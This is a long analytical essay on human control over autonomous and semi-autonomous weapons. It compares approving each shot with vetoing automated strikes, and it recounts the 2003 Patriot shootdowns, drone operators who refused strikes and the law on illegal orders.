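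Its directive partly answers this in two ways. It counts homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A swarm searching more than 300 square kilometres would have trouble meeting that test. The directive also requires a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or ask an operator for further input. Asking requires a working link, and such swarms are often used because there isn't one. Without a link, the swarm would have to break off, wasting the drones and letting the tanks escape. A commander would be tempted to avoid this by setting a large area and a long time at the start.

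The operator may have willingly approved an attack on a tank column heading to the front. When the drones arrive, one crew may be trying to surrender, or a tank may be parked beside a school. Either would be a reason to refuse, but by then no human is deciding whether to attack. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war.

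### A setting that removes the operator

Some weapons can act alone, and wait for human approval only because their owners have set them to. The Altius appears to be one. Similarly, an operator normally controls the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected American warships since 1980, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can handle.

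The Pentagon's definitions make it hard to classify a weapon that can attack on its own but whose owners don't intend it to. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected, so this weapon seems to fit both definitions. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, once before formal development and again before use, with some exceptions, including defences like the Phalanx. Commanders also need specific approval to modify a weapon to work outside the rules. The directive less clearly covers an ability that exists in the software but that nobody officially intends to use.

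These rules govern paperwork, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive requires protection against tampering and hacking by unauthorised people, but that won't stop a commander who has or obtains the authority to change the setting.

In the earlier example of a hundred drones above the president's palace, a hundred pilots can refuse to fire on the crowd while the software waits for approval. If an officer changes the setting, the drones can fire without any of the pilots. The number of people able to refuse therefore depends less on how the drones were operated before than on who can change the setting and how many others have to agree. Mako describes a related problem with ordinary military rules. Armed forces write them for equipment they expect to stay much the same for years, but a software update can give it new abilities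 a week later.

At least somebody has to decide to make the change, and that person could refuse. The pilots might also notice that they were no longer getting approval requests from the drones, and could warn others, but by then they could no longer keep the drones from firing.

### Software that hands out the targets

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the drone and its operator, the focus of all these cases, are increasingly the wrong places to look for the decision. They estimate that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Ukraine alone uses around 400 types, and keeping track of them takes software. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. It also keeps drones out of one another's way. Russia is building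 an equivalent called Svod.

Bondar and Mande expect software of this kind to eventually choose targets and decide when and with what to strike them. It might identify a truck as hostile and send the coordinates to the nearest drone, which flies there and explodes. No person would have chosen the truck, but the drone on its own would not look like an autonomous weapon because it selected nothing. Bondar and Mande therefore want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. They want the United States to build this software faster and to apply the same testing and accountability rules to it as to the weapons it commands.

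This is mostly a forecast. As they describe it, Delta coordinates people who still make the decisions and fly the drones, and a pilot who receives a target from software can still decline to attack it.

Horowitz's approach suggests that whoever switches such software on is the accountable human, like the operator who puts a Phalanx into automatic mode. But the Phalanx operator does so in response to particular missiles or aircraft already approaching the ship. A commander who let software direct hundreds of drones for a day would be making a single decision about every strike that day, including strikes on people nobody had yet seen.

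## Approving each shot versus stopping one in time

A weapon can stop depending on its operator even while the operator is still at the screen. Under opt-in firing, the weapon fires only if a person approves the shot, while under an opt-out veto, it fires unless a person stops it in time. The operator may have the same video and training in both cases, and officials can truthfully describe both as human oversight. But the operator is a refusal point only under opt-in firing, because only then does a strike require the operator to act. An operator with a veto can prevent a strike, but it goes ahead if they do nothing.

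An operator who does nothing holds up the strike if the weapon needs their approval to fire, but lets it through if they can only veto it. This is true whether they are asleep, confused, arguing with a commander or quietly unwilling to kill anyone.

### Twenty proposals a minute

Suppose software proposes 20 strikes a minute and one operator needs 12 seconds to judge each proposal, which allows five judgments a minute. If every strike needs the operator's approval, at most five judged strikes go ahead each minute while the other 15 proposals wait. If strikes go ahead unless the operator stops them, those 15 go ahead unjudged, along with any of the five that the operator lets through.

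If this operator would reject one proposal in five, requiring approval for each shot results in four strikes a minute. Letting the system fire unless the operator vetoes results in 19 a minute. With enough time to look, the operator would have stopped about three of those 19, or about 180 strikes an hour.

Four operators could judge all 20 proposals between them, and both arrangements would then produce the same 16 strikes. So the choice matters most when there are too few operators for the work. It also gives commanders different incentives, because a commander who wants more strikes has to find more operators under opt-in firing but only has to speed up the software under a veto.

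Real campaigns have been slower than this. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds across the whole force. If each had needed ten minutes of one person's attention, seven people on duty at all times could have judged them all. A proper check takes several people and often longer than ten minutes, but a rich military can hire the extra staff, so this pace doesn't force it to give up approving strikes one by one.

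Opt-in firing requires somebody to act, but they may do so without thinking. The same operator could approve all 20 proposals after three seconds on each, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes that easier. An operator with a veto can choose which five proposals to examine. If the software reliably flagged its doubtful cases, five might be enough to catch most mistakes. Flagging would help little against a criminal order, though, because software that had correctly found the people it was told to attack would have nothing to flag.

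In the example of the drones above the president's palace, an operator might object to the whole attack. If the operator has to approve each shot, they can walk out, and the drones they control won't fire until someone takes over. If the drones fire unless the operator vetoes the shot, the operator has to stay and cancel a strike every three seconds until the attack ends or a guard leads them away. After that, the strikes go ahead without the president needing a replacement. A single button that stopped every drone would make refusing easier, unless the president's staff could switch the drones back on.

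### When the link fails

If the link between the operator and the weapons fails, none of the 20 strikes go ahead under opt-in firing, and all of them do under the veto. An enemy with a jammer can therefore disarm a force that waits for approval, but jamming a force that relies on vetoes leaves no one able to call off a mistaken strike.

Designers can change what each weapon does when it loses contact. A veto weapon could hold its fire whenever the link fails, while still needing no approval for each shot. The enemy could then disarm it, too, by jamming the link, and a working link shows only that the equipment is on, not that anyone is watching. An opt-in weapon could carry out strikes that a person approved before the link failed, but those approvals go out of date, like the order to destroy a tank formation that has since scattered.

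### Who has to give a reason

Under opt-in firing, someone who wants a strike needs the operator's agreement, whereas under a veto the operator has to explain why they interfered. Air traffic researchers studied this problem when planners proposed giving aircraft more freedom over their routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods taught the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then took them through possible situations. They describe a dilemma in which a controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify overruling the pilot, but one who waits for the evidence may have too little time left to fix the problem.

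A drone operator watching a countdown faces the same dilemma, with a commander who may later ask why the target escaped. When each shot needs approval, a reluctant operator can also hold back without openly refusing, by being slow, asking for the order again or reporting a poor picture, whereas a veto is a recorded act against a strike already under way.

The records also differ for strikes that go ahead. Opt-in firing records who approved each strike and when. Under a veto, the record of such a strike contains no human act, so an investigator can't easily tell an operator who considered the target and agreed from one who was looking at another target or had left the room. More detailed logging only partly solves this. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, recorded every mouse click in a drone simulation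 and took screenshots about every two minutes. To reconstruct what operators had been doing, they still had to assume that each was paying attention to whichever drone they had selected.

An approval can mislead an investigator too, because a click doesn't prove that anyone looked. But it does identify a person who can be asked what they saw, and who knew they might be questioned when they clicked.

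### Consent and exception in experiments

Aviation researchers call it "management by consent" when an operator must approve each action, and "management by exception" when the system acts unless the operator stops it. Mitchell and colleagues tested management by exception in a simulation of armed drones that they ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Boeing. Each of their 12 participants supervised four drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. Nine were serving Air Force officers or in officer training, and none had flown a military drone.

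The researchers wrote four versions of the software and randomly assigned each person to one. In three versions, the operator armed and fired every weapon. These versions differed in how they displayed the schedule and whether they suggested changes to it. In the fourth, the software armed and fired by itself whenever the rules of engagement allowed. A countdown box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action and let the operator veto it. Everyone flew one calm session with seven changes of plan and one busy session with 13. The operator still had to notice if a target was one that the drones should not destroy.

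The veto version performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets. This is likely because an operator who is busy elsewhere can miss the chance to veto a shot at a friendly target, whereas a drone that needs approval would not fire.

The experiment had 12 people and four versions, so only about three people used each version, which is far too few to show how much more dangerous the veto was. It also compared the veto with firing by hand, not with approving a machine's proposal. The scale of automation that the researchers used includes an approval level, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human agrees, but they left that level out because they considered it similar to the veto.

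Requiring approval can also fail, because operators may not notice what is wrong with the action they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots could reject what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the problem, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction. An operator who approves an attack on the right truck might similarly miss that the software has locked on to the one beside it.

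These were trained professionals handling a few conflicts in a familiar cockpit. Olson, in *Identifying and Mitigating Risks*, a paper for the U.S. Air Force, argues that such breakdowns between crews and automation matter for every highly automated military system. Experience in a related job may not help much. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2013) compared consent and exception on an unmanned aircraft simulator using pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither, and found no significant differences between the three groups.

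Pilots prefer to approve automated actions before they happen. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents most often gave control as their main reason for preferring management by consent, and 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them at some point. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical. These considerations conflict for operators of armed drones, who are often short of time but whose task is highly critical.

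### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or only on its crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men on board.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but it received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The board also found that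 the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew fired the missile themselves, so formally the shot needed their approval. But their training had made their role close to a veto, because they needed to find a reason within a minute if they were to hold fire.

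On 2 April another Patriot mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). The battery was in automatic mode, with its launchers on standby as a precaution. When an apparent missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Only standby had been preventing a launch, so when the crew ended it, the system fired without anyone having given an order to shoot.

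In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all or nearly all of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic and its operators as trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

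### Where waiting costs lives

Missile defence is still the best case for a veto. Suppose eight missiles appear 50 seconds away from a warship. An operator who needs 12 seconds to judge each one can approve only four interceptions before the missiles hit, even if the interceptors reach them instantly. With a veto, the ship would fire at all eight unless the operator stopped it. The enemy has already attacked, so a defence that needs approval for each shot would leave the crew undefended if its operator were overwhelmed or its link failed.

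Giving the operator a veto instead of requiring consent for each shot also sacrifices less in this setting, because hardly anyone has a moral objection to destroying a missile with nobody on board. The operator is there mainly to catch errors. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an overloaded air defence officer on a ship may send orders to friendly aircraft too late to stop an enemy attack that sinks the ship, or may fail to call off a weapon heading for an airliner.

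One compromise is to use the veto for missiles and require approval for aircraft. This would help only with aircraft that the software recognises as aircraft. The Patriots in 2003 had classified the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so both would have fallen under the looser rule. The compromise therefore relies on the classification that an operator is there to check. Another option is for the ship's commander to approve the defence against a whole salvo at once, making one decision instead of eight. A person would then still have to act before the ship fired when the threat is as specific as eight missiles on a radar screen.

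The argument doesn't carry over easily to strikes on ground targets. If an operator takes 12 seconds to judge a truck, usually the worst result is that the truck may get away. Sometimes the truck is a rocket launcher about to fire at a town, and then delay can kill people there too. Commanders could reserve a veto for such cases, but they would need a rule for which trucks qualify, and under pressure they would be tempted to apply it loosely.

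### The 2026 targeting doctrine

American officials were discussing a move from approval to supervision before the present doctrine. In The Washington Times (2024), Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a shift from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

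In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the American armed services choose and attack targets. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg reported on 25 June after seeing internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a technology company's blog post about the report, quotes the doctrine as anticipating "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon had still not published the revised text in September 2026, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

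"Actions" could mean firing or earlier steps in targeting. Wondrasek reads the phrase as ending the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a newspaper account of the same Bloomberg report, says more cautiously that AI could start certain steps in targeting under human supervision. Software that turned a camera towards a suspicious vehicle without being asked would be initiating an action, and the pilot could still decline to shoot. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also reportedly warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

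The reports show that the Pentagon's doctrine now allows for software to act first, but outsiders can't check whether that includes firing. So the reports do not establish that the Pentagon has replaced approval with a veto for lethal strikes. The Air Force's targeting doctrine, released on 1 May 2026, offers a partial view because it incorporates changes from the joint doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements for reducing civilian harm among the updates, but its summary does not mention AI starting actions.

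Official assurances also leave unclear whether a human must approve each shot or only be able to stop it. CNN reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal ones. It adds that the law sets no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, made a stronger promise in March 2026. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. On a natural reading, Cooper is promising opt-in firing, but someone defending a veto could say that an operator who lets a countdown run out has also made a decision.

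Allied policies leave the same gap. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO asks for appropriate levels of judgment and care, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each shot could satisfy both phrases, and so could one that fires unless an operator stops it in time. To keep operators able to refuse, a policy would have to specify what the weapon does when nobody responds.

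The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons comes closer to this by requiring displays that operators can readily understand, for example by making clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. An operator would then at least know whether the weapon fires if they do nothing. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised the problem of time at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Even a clear display is of little use to an operator who has time to look at only five of the 20 countdowns on it.

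## When an operator can really refuse

A Reaper fires only when its pilot squeezes the trigger, so in principle every Reaper pilot can refuse. A few British and American operators have described refusing. The consequences for them and for the people they declined to kill depended greatly on whether they refused one shot, a whole mission or the job itself.

### Refusing one shot

*Inside Britain's Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018) retells a story from a book of interviews by Peter Lee about a Royal Air Force (RAF) Reaper pilot, named only as Josh. Friendly troops were approaching a compound in an area where Taliban fighters had been attacking them for days, and an armed man came out. A strike met every formal requirement, and the crew had all the approvals it needed. But small details bothered Josh, and he decided that the man was a farmer in the wrong place. When the controller on the ground told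 him over the radio, "Brothers are going to die because of you," Josh still held fire.

Josh did not disobey anyone. Chapa, a U.S. Air Force officer, explains that the controller's clearance for a Reaper to fire on behalf of ground troops is permission, not an order. The pilot must separately "consent to release" the weapon. Chapa compares the arrangement to the two keys in a nuclear missile silo.

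Either the crew or the ground commander can stop a strike, and stopping one can get people killed. Another British crew watched enemy snipers repeatedly fire on friendly soldiers through a hole in a wall and then go back indoors. The crew came close to begging for clearance to strike. The ground commander kept to the rules of engagement, which required the crew to identify the snipers again each time they reappeared, and a British soldier was shot before the attack ended.

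A second RAF pilot, who used the pseudonym Justin Thompson, flew Reapers over Afghanistan for three years. He told the campaign group Drone Wars UK that he had once refused to launch a strike despite pressure from others. He mentioned the incident only briefly but insisted that a pilot's authority is "absolute" (Cole 2017, *“It Was Incessant.” Former RAF Reaper Drone Pilot*). Commanders and lawyers could still reach the crew by telephone or text, and he recalls occasionally having to ask them to get their "long screwdriver" out of his control station (quoted in Geographical Imaginations, *The Grim Reaper*). He also thought he could have overruled a legal adviser who ordered him to halt a different strike, though he admitted that this would have been unwise. If he was right, a pilot's authority to refuse a strike also includes the authority to fire against a lawyer's advice.

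In the third British case, the crew called off a cleared attack because the sensor operator thought he had glimpsed a bystander. Lee adds that if they had fired and unintentionally killed a passer-by, they would have been safe from prosecution as long as they had followed their rules of engagement. They stopped for a moral reason. In The Conversation, Lee quotes a sensor operator who weighed such decisions by "keeping the lawyers happy, the boss happy, and letting me sleep at night".

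These cases are good evidence that RAF crews could hold back a shot everyone else had approved. They are weaker evidence about refusing criminal orders, because Josh and the crew that feared for a bystander were catching possible errors in a campaign they supported.

### Refusing a mission or a job

In 2011, Richard Rynearson, a U.S. Air Force major flying Reapers from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, learned at a briefing that his squadron's next target was an American citizen. He said on the spot that he couldn't take part, because killing a citizen without trial, outside a war zone, violated the Constitution. This account comes from a Substack post by theiceman, *Trump Says Urging Troops to Refuse Illegal Orders Is “Sedition”*, which relies on Rynearson's public statements and on military records he had posted online.

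At first his commanders left him off the schedule for that mission. Then a new commander arrived and, with a witness present, ordered him to fly it. He refused. On 23 September he received the order in writing and refused it in writing. The Air Force suspended his security clearance and moved him to an office job with little to do. He offered to resign, five years short of his pension, but the Air Force turned him down. In 2012 a review restored his clearance, noting that nobody had ever charged him with disobeying a lawful order. By his own account he went back to flying and retired honourably in 2016.

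The mission went ahead without him. Rynearson has never named the target, but the dates suggest it was Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda leader. A drone killed al-Awlaki in Yemen on 30 September 2011, one week after Rynearson's written refusal. According to a memoir by one of the drone pilots involved, the pilot controlling that drone was at Cannon, Rynearson's base.

James Klein, an Air Force captain who flew Reapers from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada between 2014 and 2018, eventually refused to fire any more missiles, and the Air Force moved him to noncombat work. Klein said his squadron made about 16 strikes in two years before the Obama administration loosened the rules in December 2016, and almost one a day afterwards. The original source is Dave Philipps's reporting in the New York Times of 15 April 2022. A version that the Las Vegas Sun (2022) printed four days later keeps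 Klein's figures but leaves out his refusal.

Stephen Lewis, an American sensor operator, asked to leave only after a strike. In late 2009 his crew received clearance to fire on a wounded man in Afghanistan, and the missile killed him. In Democracy Now!'s *2 Air Force Vets Speak Out for First Time* (2015), Lewis describes writing to his superiors soon afterwards that he didn't belong there and wanted out. Six months later he had left the Air Force. In 2015 he and three other veterans sent President Obama an open letter against the drone programme.

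These decisions affect different strikes, though all are often described as drone operators refusing. Josh's kept a missile from hitting one particular man. Klein's removed one experienced pilot from all later strikes, but other pilots could fly them. Lewis published his letter six years after he helped kill a man, so it could at most change the policy.

### Five conditions

An operator who can really refuse knows enough to see that something is wrong, has time to think, has a control that stops the strike, won't face ruinous punishment and is hard to bypass.

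Josh knew enough, because he could see the man and had learned to tell ordinary life in the area from an ambush. An RAF crew in 2011 didn't know enough. Chapa recounts that they attacked a vehicle they believed was full of explosives, but it was carrying women and children. Watching for longer doesn't always help, because it can show a man's daily routine without confirming his identity. Bennet Miller, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, worked on a team that followed an Afghan man whom their superiors had identified as a Taliban financier. The team watched him eat with his family and play with his children, and then received the order to kill him. A week later the financier's name was back on the strike list, which suggested that they had followed the wrong man. Philipps (2025), in *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say*, reports that Miller saw the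 same kind of mistake twice more.

Rynearson had plenty of time, since he heard about his mission at a briefing and argued about it with his commanders afterwards. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

Lewis's one mission in 2009 first failed the condition about control, then met it. He was watching four men on a mountain path when two Hellfires, apparently from another aircraft, killed three of them. He couldn't have stopped those missiles. His own crew was then cleared to fire on the survivor, and they controlled both the trigger and the guiding laser. Many people who make drone strikes possible never have that control. Cian Westmoreland, a technician who signed the same open letter, helped build a relay station at Kandahar that passed on signals from all over Afghanistan. His performance report later credited him with supporting more than 200 "enemy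 kills". He could have refused to build the station, but he had no way to refuse any individual strike.

Josh risked the least punishment of anyone here, because he only had to withhold consent that was his to give. Rynearson broke a direct order and lost his clearance, which also stopped his assigned military lawyer from advising him. His career survived, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, and he later told law students that "you have to be willing to lose it all". Most people aren't willing to risk that much. Miller thought some of his work was wrong but felt unable to refuse it. He became suicidal, spent time in hospital in 2019, and left the Air Force on medical grounds.

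Josh would have been hard to bypass, because the troops were already close to the compound and another crew would have needed time to arrive and find the man. Rynearson's commanders had days to find another pilot. An officer may also be able to bypass an operator by switching the weapon to a mode that doesn't require approval.

Rynearson therefore easily met the first three conditions and, as it turned out, roughly met the fourth, but the strike still happened. According to his blog, his refusal led the Pentagon's top lawyer, Jeh Johnson, to travel to the squadron to persuade its members that killing Americans in this way was lawful. Commanders who replace a refuser may still have to justify the order to everyone who heard about the refusal.

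### What the law asks of an operator

American military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is normally five years in prison, but in wartime it is death. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the rules for military trials, lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one does so at their own risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

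Operators also take a risk by obeying, because under the same manual "I was following orders" is no defence if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. This rule is the basis of the duty to refuse that instructors teach American recruits and officers.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is similar. It allows a defence of superior orders only if the accused was legally obliged to obey, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence is realistically available only for war crimes. The United States has not joined the court, but the court can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on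 a member's territory.

"Manifestly" means that the illegality is obvious from the order itself or from facts in front of the person who receives it. An order to shoot a bound prisoner qualifies. The requirement protects subordinates, since it would be unfair to imprison a 20-year-old for failing to spot a flaw that lawyers argue about. But it also encourages obedience when an order might be unlawful. An operator who obeys can argue that the illegality wasn't obvious if a court later finds the order unlawful, whereas one who refuses is guilty if the court finds it lawful. For anyone thinking only about staying out of prison, it is therefore safest to obey every order that isn't obviously criminal.

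Few orders will look flagrantly unlawful to an operator at a screen. He can see a truck, or a man with something long over his shoulder. But whether a strike is lawful may depend on who the man is, what an informant said last week, and whether a war legally exists in that place, none of which the screen shows. If a group of military lawyers has also approved the strike, a junior operator who refuses has to believe he has noticed something they all missed.

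Rynearson believed that, and wrote in his resignation letter that the order was more clearly illegal than the My Lai massacre. But the Justice Department had already written a secret memo in 2010 that considered whether the Constitution protected Awlaki, and the government maintained that it could lawfully kill a citizen abroad who was an operational terrorist leader, posed an imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured. Rynearson did not know about the memo. His commander told him the order was lawful but gave him no document to support this. A secret legal opinion is thus very useful to a government facing reluctant crews, because it makes the illegality arguable, and so no longer manifest, while the crews can't read it to judge the argument.

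Rynearson refused on legal grounds, not moral ones. He wrote that he had done things in combat that he thought immoral, without hesitation, because he understood them to be legal. The law does not protect someone who accepts that an order is lawful but can't bring himself to carry it out.

### The boat strikes and the "illegal orders" video

These questions became urgent in September 2025, when the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, reports that the campaign had killed 223 people in at least 68 strikes by late September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, had counted slightly more deaths. The strikes have continued, and Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns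 persist*, reports one on 30 November.

The Trump administration says the strikes are lawful because the United States is in an armed conflict with trafficking groups it has designated as terrorists. Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, rejected that reasoning in September 2026. He found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders, and said the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity. If a court agreed that it did, Article 33 would automatically make the orders manifestly unlawful. The court would first need jurisdiction, and War on the Rocks notes that the Rome Statute covers crimes aboard vessels registered to a member state, even on the high seas.

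Judging the attack of 2 September 2025 takes much less legal theory. American forces hit a boat, then fired a second missile that killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, published by Just Security, puts 41 minutes between the strikes. The survivors had been signalling for help, and anyone who watched the video that day had that long to consider an unusually clear picture. The Pentagon's own Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In Finley's Associated Press article *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*, Schmitt, an expert, said that if the defense secretary ordered him to kill everyone, he would respectfully decline.

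Philipps reported in December 2025 that no service member had publicly objected to the boat strikes, though a few had privately contacted groups that offer troops independent legal advice, such as the Orders Project. Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run the project, said that someone who refuses will probably face charges at once and may go to jail, while a ruling on whether the order was legal could take months or years. By the time a judge agrees with them, he said, they have lost their job and become an outcast. The Substack account of Rynearson's case mentions reports of another secret memo, which promises immunity to the troops who take part. If those reports are right, the government has removed much of the legal danger of obeying, while the danger of refusing remains.

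Wes Bryant, who controlled hundreds of airstrikes for the Air Force and later led Pentagon assessments of civilian harm, was more hopeful, telling Campbell that anyone involved in a deliberate strike can speak up and say that it is wrong. That is probably true of the analysts and controllers who help prepare the strike. Campbell also quotes an Air Force special operations veteran, who said a helicopter's door gunner may know only that the mission is against some kind of drug traffickers. A drone's sensor operator falls somewhere between them, having watched hours of video but perhaps knowing little about the intelligence behind the target.

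In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video addressed to the troops. Kelly said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump called this seditious and wrote that the lawmakers should be arrested and put on trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Kelly a letter of censure in January 2026. The administration also tried and failed to indict lawmakers involved in the video, according to a timeline in States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*.

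On 12 February 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. Charalambous and Flaherty (2026) call the ruling blistering in *Judge says Pentagon 'trampled on' Sen. Kelly's First Amendment rights*. The administration appealed, and at a hearing on 7 May the judges seemed to favour Kelly. Legis1 quotes one of them, Nina Pillard, as saying that the Naval Academy at Annapolis teaches every student the same thing.

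The case is about what a retired officer may say, so it doesn't change an operator's duties. It may well change what operators expect to happen to them if they refuse. Kelly, a senator with lawyers and a national audience, needed a court to protect him after he restated the rule. A 22-year-old sensor operator who wants to act on it has neither. Tim Parlatore, one of Hegseth's legal advisers, argued that telling troops to stake their careers on their own reading of the law would undermine the chain of command. An army in which every crew reopened every legal question couldn't fight. But Kelly was talking about illegal orders, and the government's own manual already requires troops to recognise the worst of them.

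### How much the record leaves out

These cases come from only two countries' air forces and are too few to calculate a rate of refusal from. The U.S. Air Force alone had more than 2,300 people assigned to drone crews in 2022, and thousands more have done the job since 2001.

These accounts also come from people who chose to speak or were chosen by someone else. Lee, a former RAF chaplain, asked British crews for their most memorable experiences, and Chapa warns readers not to infer from the answers how often such things happen. The pilot who spoke to Drone Wars UK did so on condition that he had some control over what it published. Lewis was campaigning against the drone programme when he told his story. The missions were secret, and almost every detail comes from the person who refused, who has an interest in having been right.

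Many more refusals probably went unrecorded. When a crew declines a shot, there are no casualties or damage to investigate, and there is no offence either, because the clearance wasn't an order. If a reluctant pilot blames a poor picture, that is hard to disprove. Others avoid the next strike by leaving. Philipps writes that many of the people who worked on a secret American task force's strikes in Iraq and Syria quit the field as soon as their assignments ended. Some of them were presumably refusing, though their files would show an ordinary change of job.

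The documented refusals are mostly those that became disputes, which probably makes refusing look more dangerous than it usually is. Rynearson's first commanders dealt with him by leaving his name off a schedule. If the new commander had done the same, Rynearson would have kept his clearance, and there would be no written order, written refusal or security review for anyone to post online.

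## Whether distance makes refusal more or less likely

Moral distance is the physical and psychological separation between a person who kills and the person killed. It combines at least four things: how far away the victim is, what the killer can see of them, how much danger the killer is in, and how many other people share the responsibility. An archer who stepped back from the enemy became safer and also saw less of the person he shot. Many critics of armed drones assume that remote crews have a great deal of moral distance and are therefore less likely to refuse, but a drone's camera lets an operator on another continent watch a man eat with his family.

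| | Physical distance | What they see | Danger from the enemy | Who shares the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman | Up to a few hundred metres | Often only a figure or a muzzle flash | High | Squad and nearby officers |
| Second World War bomber crew | Several kilometres | Buildings, fire and smoke | High | Crew and planners |
| Reaper crew in Nevada | Thousands of kilometres | One person, sometimes for weeks, and then the body | Almost none | Commander, controller, lawyer and others |
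| FPV pilot in Ukraine | Often under ten kilometres | The target, until the drone explodes | High | A team of about three and a command post |

A Reaper crew is farther away and safer than a bomber crew was, and shares its decision with more people, but it sees far more of its victims. If all four differences affect refusal, some make this crew more likely to refuse and others less likely.

### The argument that distance makes killing easier

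The best-known argument that distance makes refusal less likely is in *On Killing*, by Dave Grossman, a former U.S. Army officer. Most people are reluctant to kill, he argues, and are most reluctant when they can see the victim's face and hear the victim's pain. Distance hides both, so someone who kills from far away should feel less reluctance and refuse less often. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019) quotes Grossman's claim that he had not found "one single instance" of anyone refusing to kill at a range where they needed binoculars, radar or a camera to see the enemy.

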